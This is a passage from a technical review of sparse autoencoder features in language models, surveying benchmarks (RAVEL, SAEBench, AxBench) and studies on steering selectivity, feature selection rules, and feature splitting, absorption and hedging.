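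Let $E$ be the original entity (Paris), $E'$ the source of the new values (Tokyo) and $A$ the attribute to change. Write $y(B)$ for the model's answer to a question about attribute $B$ of $E$ after the replacement, and $B_E$ for the true value of that attribute. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all attributes, the scores are

$$\mathrm{Cause}(A) = P\big(y(A) = A_{E'}\big), \qquad \mathrm{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}| - 1} \sum_{B \neq A} P\big(y(B) = B_E\big)$$

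and the Disentangle score is the average of the two. For example, if the country changes in 80% of cases, the language stays the same in 70% and the continent in 50%, then Cause is 0.8, Isolation is 0.6 and Disentangle is 0.7.

Isolation is more forgiving than feature selectivity because it counts a side effect only if the model's answer changes, whereas selectivity also counts shifts in log-odds too small to change the answer. But the test is very strict in another respect, because a perfect score requires the model to give inconsistent answers, placing Paris in both Japan and Europe.

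*RAVEL* compared several methods on Llama2-7B. The table shows their Disentangle scores, in percent, for entities and for prompts that were not in the training data.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

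DAS learns a set of directions from examples of how the model should answer after the edit, and the multi-task version also learns from examples of what should stay the same. Both use much more supervision than the SAE, which learned its features without labels. The SAE's result is still poor, since making no edit would score about 50. This SAE was also trained on a fairly small set of Wikipedia sentences, and its reconstruction errors could change answers that should have stayed the same.

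None of the five supervised methods could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, although multi-task DAS did separate language from continent. The difficulty is therefore not due only to the SAE, and some attributes may be so linked in the model that no choice of features can separate them.

A city's country and continent can be edited separately, at least in a small model. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested four public SAEs on 40 cities. In layer 1, distributed alignment search (DAS) changed the country in 94% of cases and kept the continent in 93%. The best SAE, from OpenAI, changed the country in 95% of cases but kept the continent in only 51%. Using the model's raw neurons gave almost the same result, 96% and 46%. The model therefore had directions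 that allowed a precise edit, but the SAE's features were hardly better than neurons at making it.

The other three SAEs did worse than neurons, partly for a reason unrelated to selectivity. Chaudhary and Geiger passed the SAE's output to the model without adding back the reconstruction error. With the Bloom SAE in layer 1, this removed about half of the model's knowledge of the cities, even without any feature edits.

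### Newer results on RAVEL

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of RAVEL in a larger set of tests and applies it to SAEs of seven designs. This version covers the country, language and continent of cities, and the country of birth, field and gender of Nobel laureates. Its method for choosing features is more favourable to SAEs than the original RAVEL method. It trains a mask on 7,000 examples to find the set of features that best changes the target attribute while leaving the others alone.

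Among the SAE designs, ReLU SAEs did worst, and Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together in nested groups, did best at the usual levels of sparsity. SAEs with more than 400 active features per token also scored better than sparser ones. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that strong sparsity forces several concepts into one feature. If so, the sparsity meant to make features easy to interpret could also make them less selective.

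Three studies from 2026 give similar scores for SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues measured 0.72 for their fully trained SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports 0.706 for a widely used public SAE with about 65,000 features. That SAE's Cause score was 0.676, which implies an Isolation score of about 0.74. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.717 for one SAE design, averaged over five training runs, with 0.698 for Cause and 0.736 for Isolation.

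The best supervised method in SAEBench scored 0.87. The SAEs therefore score a little over halfway between doing nothing and the best known result. They fail to change the target about 30% of the time, and they change other attributes about a quarter of the time.

Reducing feature splitting doesn't seem to raise these scores by itself. The training method in *C2R* (2026) reduced splitting, but the resulting SAEs did about as well on RAVEL as ordinary ones.

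Chanin also checked how reliable the benchmark scores are. Repeated measurements of the same SAE gave nearly the same Disentangle score, with a standard deviation of 0.001, while the Cause score varied about twenty times as much. Another SAEBench test, targeted probe perturbation, comes closer to measuring selectivity. It switches off the features for one class, such as a profession, and compares the damage to that class's probe with the damage to the other probes. Chanin found that when the test switched off 500 features, SAEs scored worse the longer they trained, so it is probably not a good measure. He couldn't check RAVEL against artificial data with known features because it requires a real language model to edit.

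### From thousands of features to one

These RAVEL scores are for large sets of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used the SAEBench procedure to find features for a city's country in three SAEs with about 65,000 features each. The procedure selected 2,828 features in a Top-K SAE, 3,654 in a Matryoshka SAE and 12,900 in a ReLU SAE. We can therefore infer little about steering with a single feature from a score of about 0.7 for thousands of them.

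Hoang and colleagues then studied features individually, removing each one in many contexts where it was active and comparing how the model's output scores changed. If a feature had one fixed effect, these changes would all point in the same direction, but they rarely did. The changes caused by country features often had some structure, though they usually varied along several directions.

Features for copying or for following a rule in the prompt had even less consistent effects. This is expected of a feature that helps copy whatever word the prompt contains, since the right output depends on the prompt. A feature can therefore have inconsistent effects without mixing concepts, but the inconsistency makes it harder to predict what steering with it will do in a new context.

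### Which tests can detect poor selectivity?

Only Anthropic's study and the RAVEL studies compare an intended change with changes in other named concepts, as a selectivity score does. O'Brien and colleagues' accuracy tests measure general damage instead. A feature can pass such tests and still have large side effects. For example, Anthropic's anti-abortion feature hardly affected MMLU accuracy at strengths that clearly changed the model's answers on immigration.

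The language study falls in between. Its BLEU scores mainly reflect general damage, but the features did well on its question-answering test, which checks whether the content stays the same when the language changes. This result and the two impartiality features are the best evidence that single features can be useful outside of demonstrations.

In both cases the goal was broad. When a feature is supposed to affect every sentence, or every kind of bias, fewer of the accompanying changes count as side effects. The SAEs worked less well when the goal was to change one of two linked facts, such as a city's country but not its continent. Refusal is also a broad behaviour, yet steering with the refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini cut the model's accuracy in mathematics by more than half.

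## Are the wrong features being chosen?

The four-concept experiment mainly steered with features that detect a concept well. Such features may have little influence on what the model writes, and others in the same SAEs might have steered more cleanly.

### Features that detect and features that control

Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which respond to particular tokens in the text, from output features, which make particular tokens more likely in the model's output. To measure both roles, they first use a method called the logit lens to list tokens for each feature. A language model's last step turns the residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to the feature's decoder direction, skipping the layers in between. The 20 highest-scoring tokens form the feature's list, $\ell$.

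The input score compares this list with the text that activates the feature. Arad and colleagues take up to 100 sentences that activate it strongly and note the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, then

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{\lvert \{t \in T : t \in \ell\} \rvert}{\lvert T \rvert}$$

The output score requires steering. The model reads a neutral opening, "In my experience,", while the feature's activation is raised by ten times the activation of the most active feature. Let $r$ be the rank of the listed token that comes highest in the model's predictions, $p$ its probability and $\lvert V \rvert$ the size of the vocabulary. Then

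$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{\lvert V \rvert}\Big)\, p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is close to 1 for any token with a noticeable probability. The output score is therefore roughly the probability the steered model gives to the most likely token on the list.

A feature in layer 8 whose list has words such as "primary", "Primary" and "PRIMARY" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. With moderate steering, the model continued "She saw a" with an ordinary phrase about a teacher. With strong steering, it repeated "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 whose list has words for hair has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, the model wrote about "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess".

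Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of each model typically had high input scores, and those in the last third typically had high output scores. Features in between scored low on both. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often produced words that go with the listed token instead of the token itself. For example, steering with a "contact" feature made the model write about "lenses".

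This matters for the four-concept experiment, which steered Gemma-2-2B at layer 13 of 26, a depth where output scores are usually low. However, a feature with a low output score may still control the output. The score is based on how likely one token from a short list is to appear immediately after one opening. That suits a concept like hair, but a feature for the past tense could affect thousands of verbs without making any one of them likely after "In my experience,".

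Arad and colleagues first tested whether output scores predict successful steering by steering with each feature on 50 openings and counting how many listed tokens appeared in the next 20 tokens. The average was between 0.5 and 0.6 for all features. Keeping only those with an output score of at least 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4, while removing the same number of features at random made no difference. This test is partly circular because the output score and the count use the same list of tokens, so a better test needs an independent judgement of the text.

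### AxBench and its simple baselines

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called *AxBench*. For each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the unsteered model generated 72 ordinary responses. Methods that need labelled data could learn from these 144 examples.

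The steered model then answers ten general instructions per concept. Five serve to choose the steering strength and the other five to test it. A language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it includes the concept ($C$), how well it relates to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

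which is 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer with 2 points for concept and instruction but 1 for fluency scores 1.5.

The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B. The last two rows come from Arad and colleagues, who repeated the SAE test with and without a filter on the output score.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (learned edits to activations) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
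| ReFT-r1 (one learned direction per concept) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with small added matrices) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-of-means direction | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, labelled feature | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, feature that best detects the concept | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

SAEs did badly even though the concepts came from the labels of their own features. Simply subtracting two averages gave a better steering direction at layer 20. Wu and colleagues also tried replacing each labelled feature with the feature that best separated examples with the concept from examples without it. This hardly changed the scores, as expected from Arad and colleagues' distinction, because a feature that detects a concept better does not necessarily steer the model better.

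### How much does filtering help?

Arad and colleagues report that filtering improves scores two- to threefold, but they compare their filtered scores with those published by Wu and colleagues. Arad and colleagues' unfiltered scores were already higher than Wu's, possibly because they sampled different instructions and used another judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Filtering raised these unfiltered scores by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. This is still a clear improvement, but much of the threefold difference does not come from the choice of features.

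The filter removes concepts whose labelled feature has a low output score, rather than finding a better feature for them, so the average covers only the remaining concepts. The averages for the other methods in the table cover all 500. Those methods might also score higher if they were tested only on the remaining concepts, which may be easier to steer towards. The comparison therefore doesn't show that filtered SAEs match ReFT-r1 or LoRA on the same task.

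For someone with a fixed goal, such as making a model write more formally, the filter is mainly useful for showing, in about six seconds, that a feature is unlikely to work. The person still has to look for another one.

### Are interpretable features better for steering?

*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether features with clear labels are also good for steering, using 90 SAEs that covered three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each feature, a language model wrote a description from passages that activated it, then used the description to predict which of 14 new passages would activate it. The feature's interpretability score is the share of correct predictions. The measure of steering was the AxBench score, averaged over 100 features per SAE.

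They compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau_b$. For every pair of SAEs, one checks whether the more interpretable one also steers better. Without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The 90 SAEs form 4,005 pairs, and $\tau_b$ was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The more interpretable SAE was therefore the better one for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

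The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token, where $\tau_b$ was 0.54. Among SAEs with about 520 active features, $\tau_b$ was −0.22, but with only 15 SAEs per group, this value could easily be due to chance.

These figures compare whole SAEs, but steering requires choosing a feature within one, and interpretability is a poor guide to that choice. When Wang and colleagues kept only the most interpretable tenth of each SAE's features, the average steering score fell by 35% on Gemma-2-2B and 19% on Gemma-2-9B, but rose by 10% on Qwen-2.5-3B.

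One feature for the symbol "pi" in mathematical expressions had a perfect interpretability score and a steering score of 0. Another had an interpretability score of only 0.57 but a steering score of 1.32. Its description was "words related to actions or processes in various contexts", and a sample of its steered text was about The Body Shop's plans to open a new branch. That description fits almost any sentence, so a judge could find the concept in text that steering had barely changed. Some features that seem to steer well despite poor descriptions may have high steering scores because those descriptions are vague.

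Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the training loss, which does not reward control over the output. Across the 90 SAEs, those whose reconstructions better preserved the model's predictions tended to have lower interpretability ($\tau_b$ of −0.43) and somewhat lower steering scores (−0.24). Sparsity could explain part of both results, because an SAE with more active features can reconstruct more accurately, but its features become harder to describe.

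### Choosing features by how much they change the next token

Wang and colleagues also proposed a new way to choose features, which they call Δ Token Confidence. They give the model a neutral opening, turn up one feature, and measure the change in

$$C_1 = -\log p_{\max}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely next token. If steering raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.8, for instance, $C_1$ falls from 1.61 to 0.22, a change of −1.39. They rank features by the size of the change in either direction.

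| Average steering score | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selection by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selection by Δ Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Both methods clearly help. According to the abstract, the new method improves on the output score by 52.52%, but this figure is the difference in percentage points between the two methods' gains over no selection. The scores in the table are 13% to 41% higher for the new method than for the output score. Even this range may overstate the improvement, because Wang and colleagues tried several selection sizes for each SAE and kept the best. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, especially when some selections contain only a few features.

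After this selection, interpretability no longer predicted which SAEs steered best. The correlation fell to 0.08, with a confidence interval that includes zero. According to the abstract, the correlation "can even become negative". In the first version of the study, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared interpretability with the percentage gain from selection and found a correlation of −0.07, which is also indistinguishable from zero. Neither result shows that interpretability makes steering worse.

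### Choosing and labelling features with tagged text

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a reply to AxBench that partly defends SAEs. They argued that the published labels, which language models write from activating text, were part of the problem. They instead used the tags on Stack Exchange posts from eleven forums, on subjects from cooking to law.

A feature counts as detecting a tag in a post if it is active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They try shares from 5% to 95% and keep the one that works best. The match between feature and tag gets the score

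$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of posts where the feature correctly detects the tag, $FP$ the number where it detects a tag that isn't there, and $FN$ the number where it misses one. The share of posts with the tag is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is a constant set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10, so a false detection is weighted ten times as heavily as a miss. The method therefore favours features that are active throughout posts on one topic and seldom elsewhere.

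Jørgensen and Hansen drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then keep the 50 best matches. They tuned these settings on layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B and used layer 17 to check that the method also worked elsewhere.

On several forums, steering with the selected features scored about as well as the published LoRA result. Prompting was still clearly better overall, but only slightly better on the concept score alone. The selected features therefore brought up the right topic almost as reliably as a prompt did, and lost points mainly on fluency or following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

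The comparison with LoRA is loose because the LoRA score came from different concepts and layers, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not retrain LoRA on their own tags. Their tags are short, common topics such as "baseball", while many AxBench concepts are long descriptions of technical text. Prompting also scored higher with the new tags, so LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't get good results with SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests their success may not carry over to every model.

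The judge may have been too strict with SAEs in some cases. When a feature for "ornithology" made the model describe Walt Disney as a mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, the judge gave the answer no points for including the concept.

The most informative result is that performance fell only modestly when Jørgensen and Hansen removed the output score from the method. To separate the effect of feature choice from that of the new labels, they also gave the selected features their old published labels, and these features still steered better than random ones. Choosing features by what they detect can therefore work, which is hard to reconcile with a strict division between detecting and controlling.

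One possible explanation is that the two studies measure different kinds of detection. Arad and colleagues' input score is high for features that respond to a particular token, such as "primary". Jørgensen and Hansen select features that stay active over much of a post. Such features are more likely to represent the topic of the whole text, which also influences what comes next. But this would not explain why choosing the best detector failed in AxBench. It may have failed there because Wu and colleagues needed a feature for every concept on their list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the best matches.

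### Does better steering mean fewer side effects?

These studies show that the choice of feature strongly affects whether steering produces the intended concept. A poor choice is therefore a good explanation for many cases in which steering with a labelled feature does nothing. It is a weaker explanation for low selectivity, for two reasons.

First, it predicts a different kind of failure from the one Mueller and colleagues found. When they turned up their features, the target concept usually did increase, but unrelated concepts changed as well. A feature that detects a concept without controlling it should have little effect on the output when turned up, which is the kind of failure they had expected.

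A weak effect on the target is probably not the main reason for low selectivity, though it could contribute. The features that Mueller and colleagues found by gradient attribution had stronger effects but were slightly less selective.

Second, none of the new selection methods measures side effects. The output score depends on a single token from the feature's list, so a feature gets the same score whether or not it also changes the tense and sentiment of the text that follows. Δ Token Confidence doesn't depend on which token becomes more likely, so a feature that makes an irrelevant word almost certain can rank as high as one that brings up the intended concept.

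Some side effects of steering lower a model's instruction and fluency scores on AxBench. For example, a model steered with a "China" feature listed sights in Beijing when asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and scored 0. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, instruction scores mostly stayed between 1.5 and 2 with either selection method, so the selected features didn't generally make the model ignore its instructions.

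But the instruction score measures only whether the answer is related to the instruction, and the judge can be lenient. Jørgensen and Hansen asked their model to name a YouTube channel that helps students apply to graduate school. Steered with a "dinosaur" feature, it suggested names for a "dinosaur-themed YouTube channel" and dropped the subject of graduate school almost entirely. The judge still gave full marks for following the instruction, and the answer scored 1.5 overall. The judge would be even more likely to miss a smaller change, such as a shift from neutral to positive sentiment.

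Better feature selection could therefore improve AxBench scores while selectivity stays the same or gets worse. None of these studies measured both on the same features.

### What would a more selective rule have to measure?

A rule that selects for few side effects needs to know how each candidate feature affects all the concepts, including those that should stay the same. Write $\Delta_k(i)$ for the change in the log-odds of concept value $k$ when one steers with feature $i$, and $G(j)$ for the values that belong to the same concept as the target $j$. One could then choose

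$$i^*(j) = \arg\max_i \frac{\Delta_j(i)}{\sum_{k \notin G(j)} \lvert \Delta_k(i) \rvert} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta_j(i) \ge \delta$$

The fraction is the selectivity of feature $i$ for target $j$, except that a feature no longer counts as a success if it lowers the target. The minimum effect $\delta$ is needed because the fraction can be high even when the feature has almost no effect, as these invented candidates show.

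| Candidate | Effect on target | Total off-target effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 |

Choosing only by effect on the target picks A, and choosing only by selectivity picks C, which is useless. With a minimum effect of 1, the rule picks B. A fairer version would also compare the candidates at coefficients that move the target equally.

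Steering with every feature in turn would take thousands of runs, or millions for the largest SAEs. Gradients could narrow the field. If $\Pi_k$ is the probe's logit for value $k$, then clamping feature $i$ from its current activation $f_i$ to $c$ changes that logit by approximately

$$(c - f_i)\,\frac{\partial \Pi_k}{\partial f_i}$$

One backward pass per concept value gives this estimate for all features at once, so the eleven values in the four-concept experiment would need eleven passes per sentence. For off-target concepts, the average over sentences should use the absolute values of the estimates. Otherwise, a feature that makes half the sentences more positive and half more negative would seem to have no effect on sentiment.

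The approximation assumes that effects grow linearly with $c$, which becomes less reliable as $c$ moves beyond the feature's normal range, so the shortlisted features would still need real steering runs. These runs should use new sentences, because some of the thousands of candidates will appear selective by luck. Ratings of the steered text would again help check the probes.

Even then, the rule would protect only the concepts on the list. A feature chosen because it doesn't change tense, voice or domain could still make the text ruder or less accurate. Measures that need no labels, such as Duan's count of disturbed later features, might catch some of these side effects.

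Such a search would also test whether the wrong features are being chosen. If it found a selective feature for most of the eleven values, poor feature selection would largely explain the low scores in the four-concept experiment. If even the best of thousands of features had large side effects, a better selection rule could not solve the problem.

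## Do the learned features fail to match the concepts one to one?

A better selection rule can find a selective feature only if the SAE has learned one. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features, and learning one feature per concept doesn't always give the lowest loss.

Suppose that past tense and positive sentiment have perpendicular directions of length one, and that a sentence contains both at strength 1. If each has its own feature, both features are active and the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$. A single feature for the combination, pointing halfway between the two directions, rebuilds the same activation with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$. The four-concept sentences have only 48 combinations of values, so an SAE with thousands of features has room for one feature per combination.

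Steering with a feature that combines two concepts would raise both equally. In other mismatches, the decoder direction still represents only the target concept, so steering should have a weak or narrow effect on that concept without side effects.

### Feature splitting

As an SAE gets more features, a broad feature often splits into several narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tested for this in public SAEs for Gemma 2, using probes that detect a word's first letter from one or a few features. If adding a second feature makes the probe much more accurate, the concept has split. This happened for the letter L but not for N, and splitting was more common in sparser SAEs.

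An SAE can split even a yes-or-no concept into many small features with no clear interpretation. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found this for some binary properties when it studied how GPT-2 Small works out which person in a sentence receives something. The SAE's features also controlled the model less well than features built from labels.

In one example from *A is for Absorption*, a feature for "math" splits into features for "algebra" and "geometry". Turning up only the algebra feature would bring up only one part of mathematics. If three features contribute 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to the past tense, doubling the largest adds 0.4, while doubling all three would add 1. A larger coefficient on the largest feature could make up the difference, and neither adjustment would change the sentiment.

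Splitting a concept into several features causes side effects only if the concept is split according to another concept. Suppose one feature covers the past tense in positive sentences, and its direction has components of 0.8 along "past" and 0.6 along "positive". Another feature covers the past tense in negative sentences, with components of 0.8 and −0.6. Pushing 5 units along the first direction moves tense by 4 and sentiment by 3. Pushing 2.5 units along each direction also moves tense by 4 but leaves sentiment unchanged.

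Researchers disagree about what split features are. They could be concepts the model uses that small SAEs merge, or composites that training creates so that fewer features have to be active. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that larger SAEs should recover a growing list of basic concepts, starting with the most common, if the sparsity is right. About 70% of the features in their SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. Some broad features disappeared as the SAE grew but came back at still larger sizes.

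These results suggest that splitting depends partly on SAE size and sparsity. But Peng and colleagues used embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector and do not generate text, so they could not test whether the persistent features steer more selectively.

### Absorption

In absorption, a specific feature takes over some cases of a general one. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a feature for US cities that fails to activate on New York and Detroit, which have their own features.

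The sparsity penalty causes this. Text about Detroit involves two concepts, "US city" and "Detroit". If the Detroit feature's decoder direction includes both, the "US city" feature can stay off and the penalty falls, as it did for "past and positive". *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs.

The general feature misses some cases as a detector, but it can still steer well because its decoder direction stays clean. Steering with the Detroit feature also pushes the model towards US cities, but this is hardly a side effect because Detroit is a US city. Absorption could do more harm where a specific phrase belongs to two unrelated concepts. In the four-concept sentences, "the evil sorcerer" is both negative and fantasy, so steering with a feature for that phrase could push the model towards both. However, that feature is unlikely to be a top feature for either concept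 because it misses all the other phrases that express it.

### Hedging

An SAE that is too narrow to give every concept its own feature can reduce its error by mixing correlated concepts. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging and demonstrate it with a single-feature SAE. In one case, the first of two concepts appears alone 30% of the time, both appear together 10% of the time, and the second never appears alone.

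If the feature points exactly along the first concept, the average squared error is 0.10, because the SAE does not reconstruct the second concept when it appears. In an SAE without biases, the best direction has components of 0.96 and 0.29 along the two concepts and lowers the error to 0.07. Turning up this feature therefore moves the second concept about 30% as much as the first. A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent this mixing, because the mixed feature is active no more often than one that represents only the first concept.

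The sign of the side effect depends on the correlation. When the two concepts were negatively correlated, the feature learned a negative component of the second, so increasing the feature would suppress the second concept. When the concepts were independent, the feature had no such component. An SAE with enough features to represent both concepts also learned them correctly, as long as neither concept implied the other.

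To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old features had contained parts of the newly covered concepts, those parts should move into the new features. Write $\delta_i$ for the difference between the two versions of old decoder direction $i$, and $P_{\text{new}}$ and $P_{\text{rand}}$ for projection onto the new directions and onto random ones. With $L$ old features, the degree of hedging is

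$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big(\lVert P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\rVert - \lVert P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i\rVert\big)$$

In Gemma-2-2B, $h$ was much higher in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but it stayed above zero even with 65,536. Narrowing an SAE therefore reduces absorption but increases hedging. Matryoshka SAEs have the same trade-off, because their inner groups must rebuild the activation on their own and so act like narrow SAEs. Chanin and colleagues improved the balance by changing each group's weight in the loss, but could not eliminate either problem.

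### Concepts with several dimensions

Some concepts don't fit on a single direction. In language models, the days of the week tend to form a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) notes that SAE reconstructions are sums of a few directions with non-negative weights. Four features pointing up, down, left and right could therefore rebuild every day exactly, with at most two active at a time. Most of these features would not stand for any particular day.

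If Monday lies exactly to the right on the circle of days, turning up the "right" feature moves the model towards Monday, but also 62% as much towards Sunday and Tuesday, because the cosine of a seventh of a turn is 0.62. Turning it up further moves the model off the circle. This makes it hard to steer towards a specific day, but it does not explain changes in unrelated concepts. A shift from Monday to Tuesday would not count against selectivity, because both days are values of the same concept.

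In *MaxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods on concepts with many values, such as animals, countries and days. To steer the model, they replaced part of its activation with a point sampled from the region that a method assigned to the concept. Flat regions of several dimensions steered more reliably than single directions, mostly because they were centred on the concept's average activation rather than zero. Fitted curves did about as well as the best methods for days and years, which have an order. No method consistently beat prompting.

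The SAE method in this test sampled from a region centred on zero, so it lacked the main advantage of the better methods. Its results therefore don't show how well SAE features would do with a suitable centre.

### How many features does a concept need?

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, work out when one feature is enough to detect a concept. They treat a concept as a set $C$ of activations, with $D$ as the set of all the others. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so a single feature can separate the two sets exactly when

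$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D)} = \varnothing$$

Here $\mathrm{Conv}$ is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains the set, and a bar over a set means that its boundary is included. If the weaker condition $\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{D} = \varnothing$ holds, several features can detect the concept together, with the concept present only when all of them are active.

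For example, suppose sentiment lies on a line, with negative at −1, neutral at 0 and positive at 1. No single boundary isolates neutral, but two features together can, one active above −0.5 and the other below 0.5. Turning up the first would push the model past neutral towards positive. The concept "positive or negative" fails even the weaker condition, because neutral lies between its two parts. A narrow concept can also fail it if other members of its parent category lie among its own examples.

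An SAE may use several features for a concept even when one would be enough. In the four-concept experiment, a linear probe could detect each of the eleven values almost perfectly, so each value came close to meeting the one-feature condition. The low completeness must therefore come from how the SAEs were trained, not from the shape of the concepts.

### An audit with known answers

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested SAE features in a toy network where the correct directions are known. The network compresses 32 artificial concepts into eight dimensions and keeps only the 22 most important. Bal trained Top-K SAEs with 128 features on the network's activations and matched each concept to the feature with the closest decoder direction, ignoring the sign. A concept counted as recovered if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90.

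Each match then had to pass two causal tests. In the ablation test, Bal presented a concept by itself, switched off its feature and measured how far the concept's output fell. In the steering test, Bal turned on the feature while its concept was absent. Specificity is the change in the target output divided by the average change in the other outputs.

| | Well-trained SAE (*K* = 4) | Degraded SAE (*K* = 13) |
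|---|---|---|
| Concepts recovered | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Recovered, but feature never active | 2 | 3 |
| Median specificity, ablation | 133.8 | 68.3 |
| Median specificity, steering | 37.7 | 16.9 |

These results come from a rerun with tightly controlled settings. The abstract reports a higher figure from the original run, in which up to 77% of recovered features in the degraded SAE never activated when their concept was present. That is 17 of 22 matches, only one of which had met the 0.90 threshold. In the rerun, the failure rate among recovered features was 17% in the degraded SAE and 9% in the good one.

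All five failures in the rerun occurred because the toy network had stored some concepts as opposite pairs, such as concepts 1 and 8, and the SAE learned one feature for the line they share. The feature activates for concept 1 but never for concept 8, because activations can't be negative. Switching it off therefore has no effect on concept 8. Pushing it in the negative direction still steers very precisely, raising concept 8 with a specificity of 310, even though the feature never detects that concept.

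The typical steering result is less precise than its specificity suggests, because specificity divides by the average off-target change, while selectivity divides by the sum. With 31 other concepts, the median specificities correspond to selectivities of about 1.2 and 0.5, so even features that closely match the true directions have noticeable side effects in this network. These side effects occur because 22 concepts share eight dimensions, which makes their directions overlap. The overlaps should be smaller in language models.

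Bal also tested a public SAE for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts, estimating each concept's direction from the difference between two sets of prompts. Only seven matches reached a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those features never activated for its concept. The median steering specificity was 2.23, so steering moved the target concept a little over twice as much as the average other concept. A selectivity of 0.29 in the four-concept experiment implies about the same ratio. But the agreement could be a coincidence, because there were only seven features and the confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 3.54.

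One feature in this SAE was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The feature may mix these subjects, or the directions estimated for them may all reflect something else, such as how the prompts were written.

### Using neighbouring features together

If splitting weakens steering, combining the split features should strengthen it. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested this on three tasks: making text more positive, making it less toxic, and choosing which of two conflicting sources of knowledge a model uses. Existing methods rank features by how differently they activate on good and bad examples, then steer with the top *k*. The paper's method keeps fewer of the top features and fills the remaining places with features whose decoder directions are most similar to those of the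 kept features, giving less similar ones less weight.

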